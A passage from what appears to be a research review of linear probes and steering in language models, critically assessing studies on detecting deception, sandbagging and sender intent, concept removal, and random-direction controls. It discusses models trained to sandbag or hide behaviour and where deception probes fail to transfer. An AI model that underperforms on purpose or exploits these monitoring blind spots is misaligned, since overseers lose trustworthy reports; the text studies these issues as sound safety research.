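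Filtering out revealing text can also give ambiguous results. If a researcher leaves the revealing tokens in the prompt but skips them when averaging the probe's scores, later activations may still contain information from those tokens, because attention carries it forward. If the researcher instead deletes the text before running the model, the model may no longer be planning to deceive. A lower score could then mean either that the probe relied on the wording or that the deception was gone.

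The models trained to hide their behaviour avoid this problem, but their results are also ambiguous. Training could teach a model to get certain questions wrong by habit, without representing the answers as deliberate failures, and a probe for intention should then find nothing. The AUROC of 0.51 shows that the probe didn't detect sandbagging in these models, but not whether they were failing on purpose.

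*Telling FIBS* (2026) argues that detecting many kinds of deception may require richer training data and probes that are not limited to one linear direction. It reports highly effective probes in a setting with a hidden goal where earlier probes had failed. According to its title, these probes catch deception that the model doesn't put into words. If this result holds up, some linear probes fail because of their design or training data, not because the activations lack the information.

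Some probes score highly without access to the deceiver's activations. *AgentDecept* gave a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, records of what Google's Gemini had done as an agent, and applied a probe to GLM's activations. The probe's AUROC of 0.979 shows that a model can recognise falsification in another model's behaviour. This could be useful for auditing, but any information about Gemini's intentions had to reach the probe through the text of the records.

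### A different kind of lie

Probes often fail when the type of deception changes. Ying and colleagues wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one type worked well on the others but performed close to chance on two sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

In the first set, the model changes its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled the *true* ones as lies. A probe trained on the second set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of statement.

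The labels partly explain this reversal. A probe that detects factual truth could do well on the training set by scoring true statements as lies, and it would then rank ordinary statements backwards. The result shows that "untrue" and "contrary to what the user expects" are different targets, but the model may still have a general representation of truth.

The reversal from role-play to sandbagging mentioned at the start came from a larger set of transfer tests on five small models, published in August 2026. When probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another, their average AUROC was 0.468 over all 30 combinations of model and datasets, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from their own datasets. Differences in format may explain some of this drop, because the role-play data are free dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. A 70B model wrote the responses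 that the small models read, so these tests don't show what happens inside a small model when it deceives.

The reversal also depends on how researchers build the probe. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic regression probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging, using Llama 3.1 8B and datasets from the same source. Their AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.157 for this model in the August tests. They used a layer near the middle of the network, which earlier work had found best for transfer, while the August probe used a layer about a quarter of the way through. The studies may differ in other details too, but a result that changes this much is a weak basis for claims about how a model represents deception.

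### Lies told in character

Role-play makes it harder to decide what counts as a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) had three models answer factual yes-or-no questions as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The study kept questions that the assistant consistently answered correctly, and counted a character's answer as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's.

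In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so the system prompt alone revealed the label. For the second test, von Klinski and colleagues placed the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. Three further tests each separated truth from something that usually goes with it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable.
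- **The character's belief.** The prompt gives the character a false private belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The model must put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with probes listed by their training data, were:

| Training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
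|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

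The first two rows are Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training sets. Their instruction probe did well when the system prompt revealed the label and fell below chance when it didn't. This again suggests that the probe responds more to the instruction than to the lie.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on the true and false facts plus examples in which the system prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly. The label still depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a correct answer is no longer always a compliant one. The probe also worked on the characters, which were not in its training data.

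However, compliance doesn't explain all the failures. The probe in the third row almost completely reversed the ranking in the compliance test, but it scored 0.901 with the same character prompt, where the true answer also goes against the prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, a different probe scored almost perfectly in all three further tests but only 0.171 with the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain.

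Their labels also leave out the intention to mislead. A user who asks the model to play a flat-earther isn't deceived when it says the earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition for safety reasons, because the user sees the same false content whatever the model's reason for writing it. By that standard, the new probe is very good. But a probe for intention could reasonably give a low score to a model playing a requested role, so failing this test doesn't count against it. Because the dataset excludes questions that the assistant got wrong, it also can't be used to distinguish statements that are false from statements that the model represents as false.

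### Several directions, or one hidden by confounds?

Researchers have proposed two explanations for failed transfer. A model might represent different kinds of deception along different directions, so no single probe could detect them all. Or it might have a general direction for deception that probes miss because their training data contain confounds.

Kumar favours the first explanation. He trained probes on factual lies, role-play and statements that contradict the model's beliefs, and found AUROCs as low as 0.147 when he tested a probe from one dataset on another. Choosing a better layer for the test data didn't help on average, which would suggest that the directions differ. But the averages he reports for this check don't match his transfer results. For the 27B model he gives an average of 0.602 before the change of layer, while the six scores in his transfer matrix average 0.42.

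Kumar also claims to have decisively rejected the idea of a single direction, because a probe limited to the first principal component reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and it may mainly reflect topic or length. Kumar's logistic regression probes each use a single direction too, and they reached at least 0.998 on the same data. The test shows that the direction separating the two classes isn't the one with the most variation. The evidence against a universal direction has to come from the failed transfers.

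Ying and colleagues combine the two explanations, arguing that general and specific directions coexist. Their main evidence for a general direction is that a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on each. But as in the earlier example with four datasets, the probe may only have learned which clusters to put on the "lie" side. Holding out each dataset in turn would be a better test. The good transfer among the five ordinary types of statement is stronger evidence, but it concerns truth, not deception.

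They also measured how similar two probes are, taking into account how the test data vary:

similarity = **w**_A · Σ**w**_B / √((**w**_A · Σ**w**_A)(**w**_B · Σ**w**_B))

**w**_A and **w**_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for cosine similarity. Two probes can therefore have very different weights and still agree, if the weights differ only in directions along which the activations barely vary. But the formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. When the second probe was trained on that dataset and classifies it almost perfectly, any probe that correlates with it must do well too. The measure also can't show why two probes disagree.

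Jayabahu's game provides a better argument for the second explanation. He told Llama 3.1 8B to lie to the rival, using 14 different wordings of the instruction, and trained a new truth probe for each wording on conversations with the ally only. On conversations with the rival, the AUROCs of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained with a fifteenth wording and kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, both the new probe and the fixed probe were perfectly accurate with the ally, but with the rival the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. A linear probe could therefore detect the truth with both the ally and the rival, but the new probe used a different direction that fitted its training data equally well.

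Directions from the game don't always transfer, though. Jayabahu trained probes on the stated secret value and tested them on the value the model had to work out. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on the worked-out value reached 1.000.

### Repairs that restrict the probe

If confounds hide a useful direction, it may help to stop the probe from using most of the activation. Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 100 principal components of the role-play data and looked for a small set that transfers. They first chose components using labels from the target dataset, though they always trained the probe's weights on role-play. Then they had a language model read examples at both ends of each component and judge, without any target data, whether the contrast would carry over to other situations. The AUROCs were:

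| Target | Full activations | Chosen by language model | Chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report hiding insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The components the language model chose closed 78% of the gap between the other two columns for insider trading and 25% for sandbagging. On a third target, the full probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

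Yoo and Skapars take the last column as evidence that a small transferable subspace exists. But choosing components with target labels can produce good transfer even if the two datasets share no concept of deception. Suppose the direction that role-play training gives each component is right for sandbagging only by chance. About 50 of the 100 components would have the right direction, and a search guided by sandbagging labels could pick the most useful of them. The resulting probe would also work on new sandbagging examples. Repeating the search with randomly reversed components would show how much of the 0.832 could come from this selection.

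The middle column is better evidence because the language model never saw the target data. The rise from 0.706 to 0.881 suggests that the role-play probe relied on features specific to the role-play dataset even though more general ones were available. But this result comes from one model and one training set, and the gain on sandbagging could be small because sandbagging involves a different direction.

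In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) restricted the probe in another way. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the principal components of these averages. Then they trained probes on examples from other datasets, using only each example's position along the first three components.

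Transfer improved for most pairs of deception datasets, especially where it had been poor, but some probes got worse on new examples from their own dataset. A higher score also doesn't always mean that a probe detects deception. If the original probe ranked a dataset in reverse, with an AUROC of 0.2, and the new one scores 0.5, that counts as a gain of 0.3, but the new probe does no better than chance. The method may also detect whether the model is playing a dishonest character, which is different from trying to deceive the user, as the flat-earther example shows.

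More varied training data may also help, though Kumar overstates how much by attributing one probe's collapse entirely to narrow training data. That probe, for the 27B model, fell to an average AUROC of 0.485 when the model had to answer in styles such as slang or Shakespearean English. After he added four other styles to the training data, the average on styles not used in training was 0.983. But he had also switched from layer 27 to layer 34, where the probe already scored 0.921 without the added styles. The added styles account for only 0.06 of the improvement, and the rest must come from the new layer or other differences between the two experiments.

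So far, the repairs work best for factual truth. Adding negated statements or orders to answer wrongly to the training data produces probes that track truth across many changes of wording and role. This fits the view that confounds had hidden a fairly general direction. For an intention to mislead, we can't yet tell which of the two explanations is right, because the datasets' labels are based on something else, such as an instruction, a motive or a false answer.

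Intention is also hard to isolate in principle. A model's activations at a given token depend only on its weights and the text up to that token, so one model can't have two different intentions after reading the same text. Any comparison within one model therefore needs different texts, and the probe may detect that difference instead of intention. Researchers could instead compare two versions of a model, one trained to give certain wrong answers in order to mislead and one trained to believe that those answers are correct. Both would read and write the same words, so a probe could distinguish them only by a difference between the models.

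## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

A model can carry information that has no effect on its output. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model refuses a request whenever the first is above zero. A probe might read the second number perfectly, but changing that number would not affect the decision. Language models probably carry a lot of unused information, because information about the words stays in the activations unless a later layer cancels it.

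Belinkov calls this disconnect between the probe and the model a main limitation of probing. How easily a probe can decode a property may still indicate whether the model uses it. He cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which a property's description length correlated with whether a model's predictions followed that property.

### Information that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that don't help with their task. They trained small networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the classification. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of examples with mixed tenses.

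Probes identified the tense of new sentences about equally well whether the network had been trained on mixed tenses or only on the past tense. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.9% with mixed tenses and 82.8% with the past tense alone. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the test for whether the subject was singular or plural, and likewise for the object. Across all three properties and four types of network, accuracy never differed between the two versions by more than 2.7 percentage points.

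Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large amount of text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 60–64%. That was still above the 50% expected from guessing, and it was again about the same whether or not the training data varied in tense.

These probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers, and the models were much simpler than current language models. But the result shows that a probe can score well on a property that is useless for the model's task.

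### Removing a property from the activations

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts the word at each position in a sentence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as a word's grammatical class, from the activations.
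2. Remove the direction the classifier uses. For a single direction **w**, the new activation is **x**′ = **x** − (**w** · **x** / **w** · **w**) **w**, which always has a score of zero along **w**.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until a classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the final activations to the rest of the model and measure how much worse its predictions become.

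If the property has several possible labels, each round removes one direction per label. With 12 word classes, for example, Elazar and colleagues removed 264 directions from activations with 768 numbers. Removing that many directions could damage the model's predictions whatever the directions represent, so as a control they removed 264 random directions instead.

BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any removal, because in this test it had already seen the word in question. The results at the last layer, in percent except for the number of directions, were:

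| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Correct words after removal | Correct words after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Word class (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

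Removing word class damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the predictions depend on something in the 264 directions removed. Removing phrase boundaries did no harm, although probes could detect them well. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 of the 768 directions at random already destroyed most of the predictions.

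The phrase result applies only to the last step of the model, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. The result also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and BERT had to work it out from context, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%.

In a second control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the loss of word class could explain the damage. They gave the correct class back to the model as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, so supplying the class was enough to make up for the loss. When they did the same with grammatical relations, accuracy rose only to 73.8%, which suggests that the procedure had also removed other useful information.

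The model's mistakes also fit the explanation. With word class removed, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and" and "final" in place of "a". In 12,700 cases where the correct token was an article, conjunction or punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the removal. These errors are more informative than a fall in overall accuracy because they show that the removal affected the intended distinction.

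### When removal deletes the wrong thing

The procedure removes whatever the classifiers use, and a classifier can use features that are only correlated with the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that a classifier can do this even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof concerns classifiers that leave the widest possible gap between two classes. If a correlated feature also separates the examples closest to the boundary, giving it some weight widens the gap.

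The two-coordinate example used earlier shows the consequences. The numbers represent intent and sentence form, and they always agree in the training data. A probe for form and a probe for intent therefore both get the direction (2, 6). Removing that direction changes the intent number to

new intent = 0.9 × intent − 0.3 × form

Suppose the model looks only at the intent number and refuses when it is above zero:

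| Prompt | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent, "harmful" form | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Benign intent, "benign" form | (−1, −3) | (0, 0) |
| Harmful intent, "benign" form | (1, −3) | (1.8, −0.6) |
| Benign intent, "harmful" form | (−1, 3) | (−1.8, 0.6) |

The model can no longer distinguish the prompts in the top two rows. A researcher who meant to remove form would conclude that the model had been using it, although the model had used only intent. In the bottom two rows, intent has become stronger. The model's decision now also depends on form.

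*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable* reports the same failure in trained classifiers. In one task, a classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never". The classifier was trained on examples in which negation did not vary, so that it would not learn to rely on negation. Removing negation should therefore not have changed its accuracy. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, accuracy eventually fell to chance.

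Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the property to remove. When the two agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after several rounds of removal. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's prediction by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal began.

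The control with random directions would not reveal this mistake, because random directions don't target the correlated feature. A better safeguard is to train the removal classifiers on a crossed design, where intent and form vary independently.

### Steering and random directions

Steering changes the activations by adding a direction to them:

**x**′ = **x** + α**v**

Here **v** is the direction, often a difference of means, and α sets the strength. The researcher adds α**v** at one or more layers while the model processes the prompt or generates text, then compares the output with and without it.

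A change in the output doesn't by itself show that **v** is special, since any large change to the activations can disturb a model. Researchers also need to repeat the experiment with many random directions of the same length as a control. They can make each one by drawing a random number for each position in the activation and scaling the result to the length of **v**. The effect of **v** should clearly exceed the range of effects from these directions. In the study of reasoning modes discussed earlier, an apparent success proved to be a null result under this control.

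A direction can easily pass this control even when most of it is sentence form. In an activation with n numbers, a random direction typically has about 1/√n of its length along any particular direction. With 4,096 numbers, that is 1/64. The direction (2, 6) has a length of 6.3, so a random direction of that length would typically change the intent number by about 0.1, while (2, 6) changes it by 2.

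To rule out a confound such as form, the researcher also needs to steer with a direction for form, which can come from prompts that have the same intent and differ only in form. If adding this direction changes the number of refusals as much as adding the supposed intent direction does, the steering result is not evidence that the supposed intent direction represents intent. This could well happen, because models can react to surface features too. Llama 2 refused many harmless questions that contained violent words, so adding a direction that represented only violent wording might make such a model refuse more often.

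### What each result shows

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient, meaning that adding it can produce the behaviour. Removal tests whether a direction is necessary, meaning that the behaviour depends on it. Neither test identifies the concept that the direction represents:

| Result | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering beats random directions | Something in the direction can change the output | A confound in the direction drives the behaviour |
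| Steering has no clear effect | This push had little influence on the measured behaviour | The layer, strength or direction was wrong, or the test was too small |
| Removal does more damage than random removal | The output depends on something that was removed | The removal also deleted a correlated feature |
| Removal does no clear damage | The output doesn't need the removed directions at that layer | The model has another copy of the information, or works it out again |

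Later layers may restore a property that was removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed word class from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. A model that restores a property this way might behave normally after the removal even if it relies on the property.

The same direction can pass the steering test and fail the removal test. In the two-coordinate example, a prompt of neutral form has zero as its second number. Adding (2, 6) moves a benign prompt of this kind from (−1, 0) to (1, 6), so the model refuses it. Removing the same direction moves a harmful prompt only from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.3), so the model still refuses it. The direction contains enough intent for steering to work, but because it is mostly form, removing it leaves most of the prompt's intent in place.

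A 2026 forum post reports a similar split in real models. It proposes testing separately whether a direction can detect, steer and remove a behaviour, because a direction that does one of these may not do the others. In Gemma 2, removing the logistic regression direction reduced refusals, but removing the difference-of-means direction did not. For sycophancy in Llama 3, only removing the difference-of-means direction worked. The pattern is tentative because the post covers only two behaviours in four model families and has not been peer reviewed.

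### Detecting and steering safety-relevant behaviours

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026, preprint) compares detection and steering for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. It uses directions found by difference of means, logistic regression, and an "attention" probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

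Their main measure of steering was the model's judgement of a transcript. They steered the tokens of a transcript without the behaviour and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. With D as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

effect = (D steered − D unsteered) / (D for transcripts with the behaviour − D unsteered)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the steered transcript looks to the model like one that has the behaviour. On test data that differed from the training data, the results at the highest strength were:

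| Direction | Deception: AUROC | Deception: effect | High stakes: AUROC | High stakes: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.654 | 0.35 | 0.737 | 1.34 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.04 | 0.774 | 0.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.657 | 0.21 | 0.755 | 0.68 |

Logistic regression was the best detector in both cases but had the weakest steering effect. Part of the difference in steering may come from the lengths of the steering vectors. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that adding one unit would move the average transcript without the behaviour to the average one with it. Only the difference of means can do this exactly. Any other direction can only match the two averages' scores along that direction, which takes a shorter vector than the difference of means. For example, a direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with the difference of means gives a vector 30% as long.

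For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio report that the pattern reversed, with difference of means detecting best and the attention probe steering best. But the difference-of-means detector used only the last token, and they didn't steer with it. Among the three directions they did steer with, the attention probe was best at both detection (AUROC 0.861) and steering (effect 0.77). They acknowledge that the reversal may be due to which directions they tested.

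The effects on deception are also less clear than the table suggests. Pushing in the opposite direction should have made the transcripts look less deceptive, but at the highest strength it made them look more deceptive, by 0.12 for difference of means and 0.22 for logistic regression. At least some of the change therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in general rather than from affecting deception specifically. Comparing the three trained directions with each other can't show how much, but comparing them with random directions of the same length could.

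Steering also changed the model's judgement much more than its behaviour. Another language model rated how deceptive the model's own replies to the deception prompts were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.7 without steering, and steering never moved it by more than 1.3 points. For sycophancy, steering with the difference-of-means direction at medium strength raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4, but the model's judgement moved the other way and the replies became much less coherent. A direction can therefore change how a model classifies a conversation without controlling how the model behaves in one.

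### Tracing what feeds into a probe

Circuit tracing follows a result back through the model to the internal features that produced it. Researchers usually trace the model's choice of the next token. Palit, Draye and colleagues instead traced a probe's score, mainly in Gemma 2 2B (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, preprint, August 2026). They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, which approximate each MLP's output as a sum of a few features that are easier to interpret. This let them calculate how much each feature contributed to the probe's score on a given prompt.

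One probe was meant to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. Its most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts. Palit and colleagues suggest that this feature detects the type of text rather than the sentiment. A feature that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so this finding doesn't show that the probe separates the two classes by type of text. But the feature could shift the scores of texts that aren't film reviews, which would make a fixed threshold unreliable.

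The toxicity probe is more relevant to the question of intent, but it could detect toxicity from vocabulary. Palit and colleagues trained it on pairs of toxic sentences and cleaned-up versions with the same meaning, which kept the topic the same but not the offensive words. When they traced the probe's signal, two features from the model's first layer carried most of what they could identify. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. This contradicts their claim that training on these pairs prevents the probe from relying on topical keywords and isolates the intent to harm.

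Palit and colleagues also removed features to see whether those behind the probe's score affect what the model writes. They compared the features that contributed to the score with those that contributed to the next token:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Contributed only to the probe's score | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
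| Contributed only to the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Contributed to both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separate mechanisms. The middle rows are weak evidence for this, because they chose those features for contributing to one result and not the other. The last row shows considerable overlap. Removing the shared features lowered both scores more than removing the probe's own features did, and it often changed the next token as well. A single token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, since a model could give the same next word after the removal and still finish the sentence differently.

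## How strong is the evidence that models represent intent apart from wording?

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) claims that language models represent what a sender wants from a message, even when the models' replies ignore it. The study looks at people who share something they have made and want either praise or criticism. This distinction is closer to intent than harmfulness is, because the work being shared stays the same and only the sender's aim differs.

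### Sixty objects and sixteen opening clauses

Kwon wrote two messages about each of 60 objects, for a total of 120. Both messages about a birdhouse, for example, end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the opening shows what the sender wants:

- Praise: "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one."
- Criticism: "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish."

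There are eight such openings for each intent. Kwon ran the messages through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and took the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model would reply. The probe was a logistic regression on at most 40 principal components of these activations. Kwon trained it on seven pairs of openings, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until every pair had served as the test. A bag-of-words classifier went through the same procedure. The accuracies were:

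| Layer | Probe | Best of ten runs with shuffled labels | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Probes on five other models with up to 14 billion parameters also reached 1.00. On the base versions of two models, accuracy was 0.99.

### What the identical ending controls for

Kwon argues that the probed position carries no surface signal because the ending is the same for both intents, but this is true only of the last token's input embedding. Attention can carry information from the opening words to the last token, and without that information the probe could not detect the intent there.

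Kwon also tested a deliberately leaked version, in which the openings for the two intents used distinct vocabulary and none were held out. The probe scored 1.00 at every layer, including layer 6, which shows that surface cues from the opening also reach the identical ending. The case for intent therefore depends on the held-out openings, since making the endings identical doesn't remove those cues.

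Kwon also sees the rise from 0.74 to 1.00 as a sign that the model computes the intent, since a surface signal would be strong from the start. The leaked version supports this for memorised words. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar rise for harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, where activations line up with a harm direction only after about layer 8, and the pattern held across paraphrases and in four model families. But a model also needs several layers to work out properties such as tone and topic, so a rise with depth can't distinguish intent from them.

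The 120 messages amount to only about 16 independent tests, because messages with the same opening are nearly identical and the probe probably classifies them the same way. Random guessing would get all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts, so luck can't explain the perfect score at layer 24. The accuracy of 0.74 at layer 6 is much less certain than it looks, because it corresponds to about 12 out of 16, which random guessing would match or beat about 4% of the time.

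The shuffled labels make chance scores look less variable than they are. If Kwon shuffled labels among individual messages, a useless probe's accuracy would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.05, and the best of ten runs would be about 0.57, similar to the reported values. If each opening got a random label instead, the typical difference would be about 0.125, and the best of ten would be about 0.69. The later layers would still pass easily, but layer 6 only barely.

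*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) shows how lenient a permutation test can be. It used a probe to look for the content of prompts written in various codes. The probe passed a permutation test for 14 codes, but it passed a stricter comparison with text that the model could not decode for only two.

### Would sentence embeddings pass the same test?

A bag-of-words classifier is unlikely to do well on held-out openings, because it can't apply what it has learned about "mistakes" to "flaws". A classifier that uses sentence embeddings could do this without using the model that Kwon probed.

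Kwon used sentence embeddings to score the model's replies, but not as a baseline for the probe. Such a baseline would probably do well, because most of these openings state fairly directly what the sender wants. Choo and colleagues' probe beat a sentence-embedding baseline in their study of what a query requires, but their queries were far more varied than Kwon's messages.

A tie wouldn't refute Kwon, but it would mean that telling these messages apart takes only a general sense of what the opening says. Messages whose topic and tone suggest the wrong intent would be a harder test for both.

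### Requests, hints and tone

Kwon tested several other explanations with new messages. The results were:

| Messages | Models | Probe | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both openings contain a request | 4 | 0.89–1.00 | 0.69 |
| The opening only hints at the intent | 6 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.65 |
| Hints at wanting support or practical help | 6 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.57 |
| Hints, trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones | 2 | 0.63–0.83 | not given |

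The first row addresses a flaw in the original messages. "Be blunt" is an instruction, but the openings for praise contained no instructions, so the probe could have been detecting whether a message had one. In the new version, people who want praise also ask for something, for example "please just celebrate this with me". Some explicitly reject feedback, so a probe that responded to any mention of feedback would make mistakes. However, the two kinds of request use different words, which raises the bag-of-words score to 0.69.

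In the second row, the sender never says what they want. One opening mentions that the object is a birthday present for the sender's mother, and another that it is going into a portfolio. The probe's high accuracy could mean that the model infers the intent, or that the probe distinguishes family occasions from professional ones. The labels are Kwon's own judgement of what such a sender would want, and someone making a birthday present might well want to hear about a flaw before wrapping it. Asking other people to guess the intent from the messages would show how clear these hints are.

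The fourth row reports a test of whether the probe detects warmth. Kwon used messages that paired each intent with both a warm and a neutral tone. When the probe was trained and tested on the same tone, its accuracy was 1.00. When it was trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones, accuracy fell to 0.83 for Qwen 3B and 0.63 for Llama 8B. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 0.75 to 0.80. Much of what the probe learned in one tone therefore did not carry over to the other.

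Part of the drop could be due to a misplaced threshold, which one could check with the AUROC. Kwon also reports that the directions for intent and warmth are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08 to 0.16. But two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still give similar scores, so the transfer results are better evidence. They suggest that Qwen has a partly shared representation of intent, but the evidence for Llama is weak.

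Finally, Kwon applied the probe trained on the original messages to 23 messages that did not follow the template, such as one about running a first 5k. The probe classified all of them correctly. This is a promising sign that it can handle new wording, but the same person wrote both sets of messages. Kwon calls the experiment a smoke test and doesn't claim that it represents real use.

### Steering towards praise

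When a sender wanted praise, Qwen 3B gave it without adding feedback in only 65% of its replies. Kwon used a list of phrases to detect feedback, and the results matched the majority verdict of three human raters on 88% of a sample of 60 replies. Two other models had similar rates, but the remaining three already respected the sender's wish 82% to 93% of the time.

Kwon then tried to close the gap by steering. The difference-of-means direction at layer 24, where the probe had scored 1.00, didn't work, and stronger steering tended to increase the unwanted feedback. Kwon switched to the logistic regression direction and searched for a better layer. At layer 30, steering raised the rate from 0.65 to 0.82 at half strength and 0.98 at full strength. Telling the model directly what the sender wanted gave a rate of 0.93.

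Because Kwon changed the direction and the layer together, we can't tell which change mattered. The result also differs from those of the truth and deception studies described earlier, where difference of means was the better direction for steering. The probe at layer 24 detected intent perfectly, but its direction evidently did not control the reply at that layer.

The real direction only narrowly beat the best random direction, despite the jump from 0.65 to 0.98. Kwon steered 24 messages in both directions. Steering towards criticism produced 17 replies that offered feedback, and steering towards praise produced 3, a difference of 14. Among 48 random directions of the same length, the largest difference was 13. For Qwen 7B, the difference was 16 for the real direction and 15 for the best random one. Beating all 48 controls gives a p-value of 0.02.

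That is some evidence of a specific effect, but the margin is a single reply. The real direction also had an advantage because Kwon chose the layer where it worked best and tested the random directions only there. Choosing the layer on half of the objects and testing on the other half still gave a rise from 0.70 to 1.00 for Qwen 3B, but this check didn't include random directions.

The outcome also depends on reply length. With replies of up to 100 tokens, the difference for Qwen 3B fell to 4, while the best random direction reached 12. Llama 8B showed the opposite pattern. It tied with the controls on short replies and beat them by 7 to 3 on longer ones. For messages about support and practical help, steering did no better than random directions.

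It's also unclear what the successful direction changes. When the sender had asked for feedback, steering towards praise cut the share of replies containing it from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Steering may make the model represent the sender as wanting praise, or it may simply suppress feedback. Kwon rejects the second explanation because the direction has a cosine of only 0.09 to 0.13 with one fitted to whether replies contained feedback. This is weak evidence, because directions with a low cosine can still have the same effect on a reply. Asking the steered model what the sender wanted would be a more direct test.

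### Harmfulness and refusal

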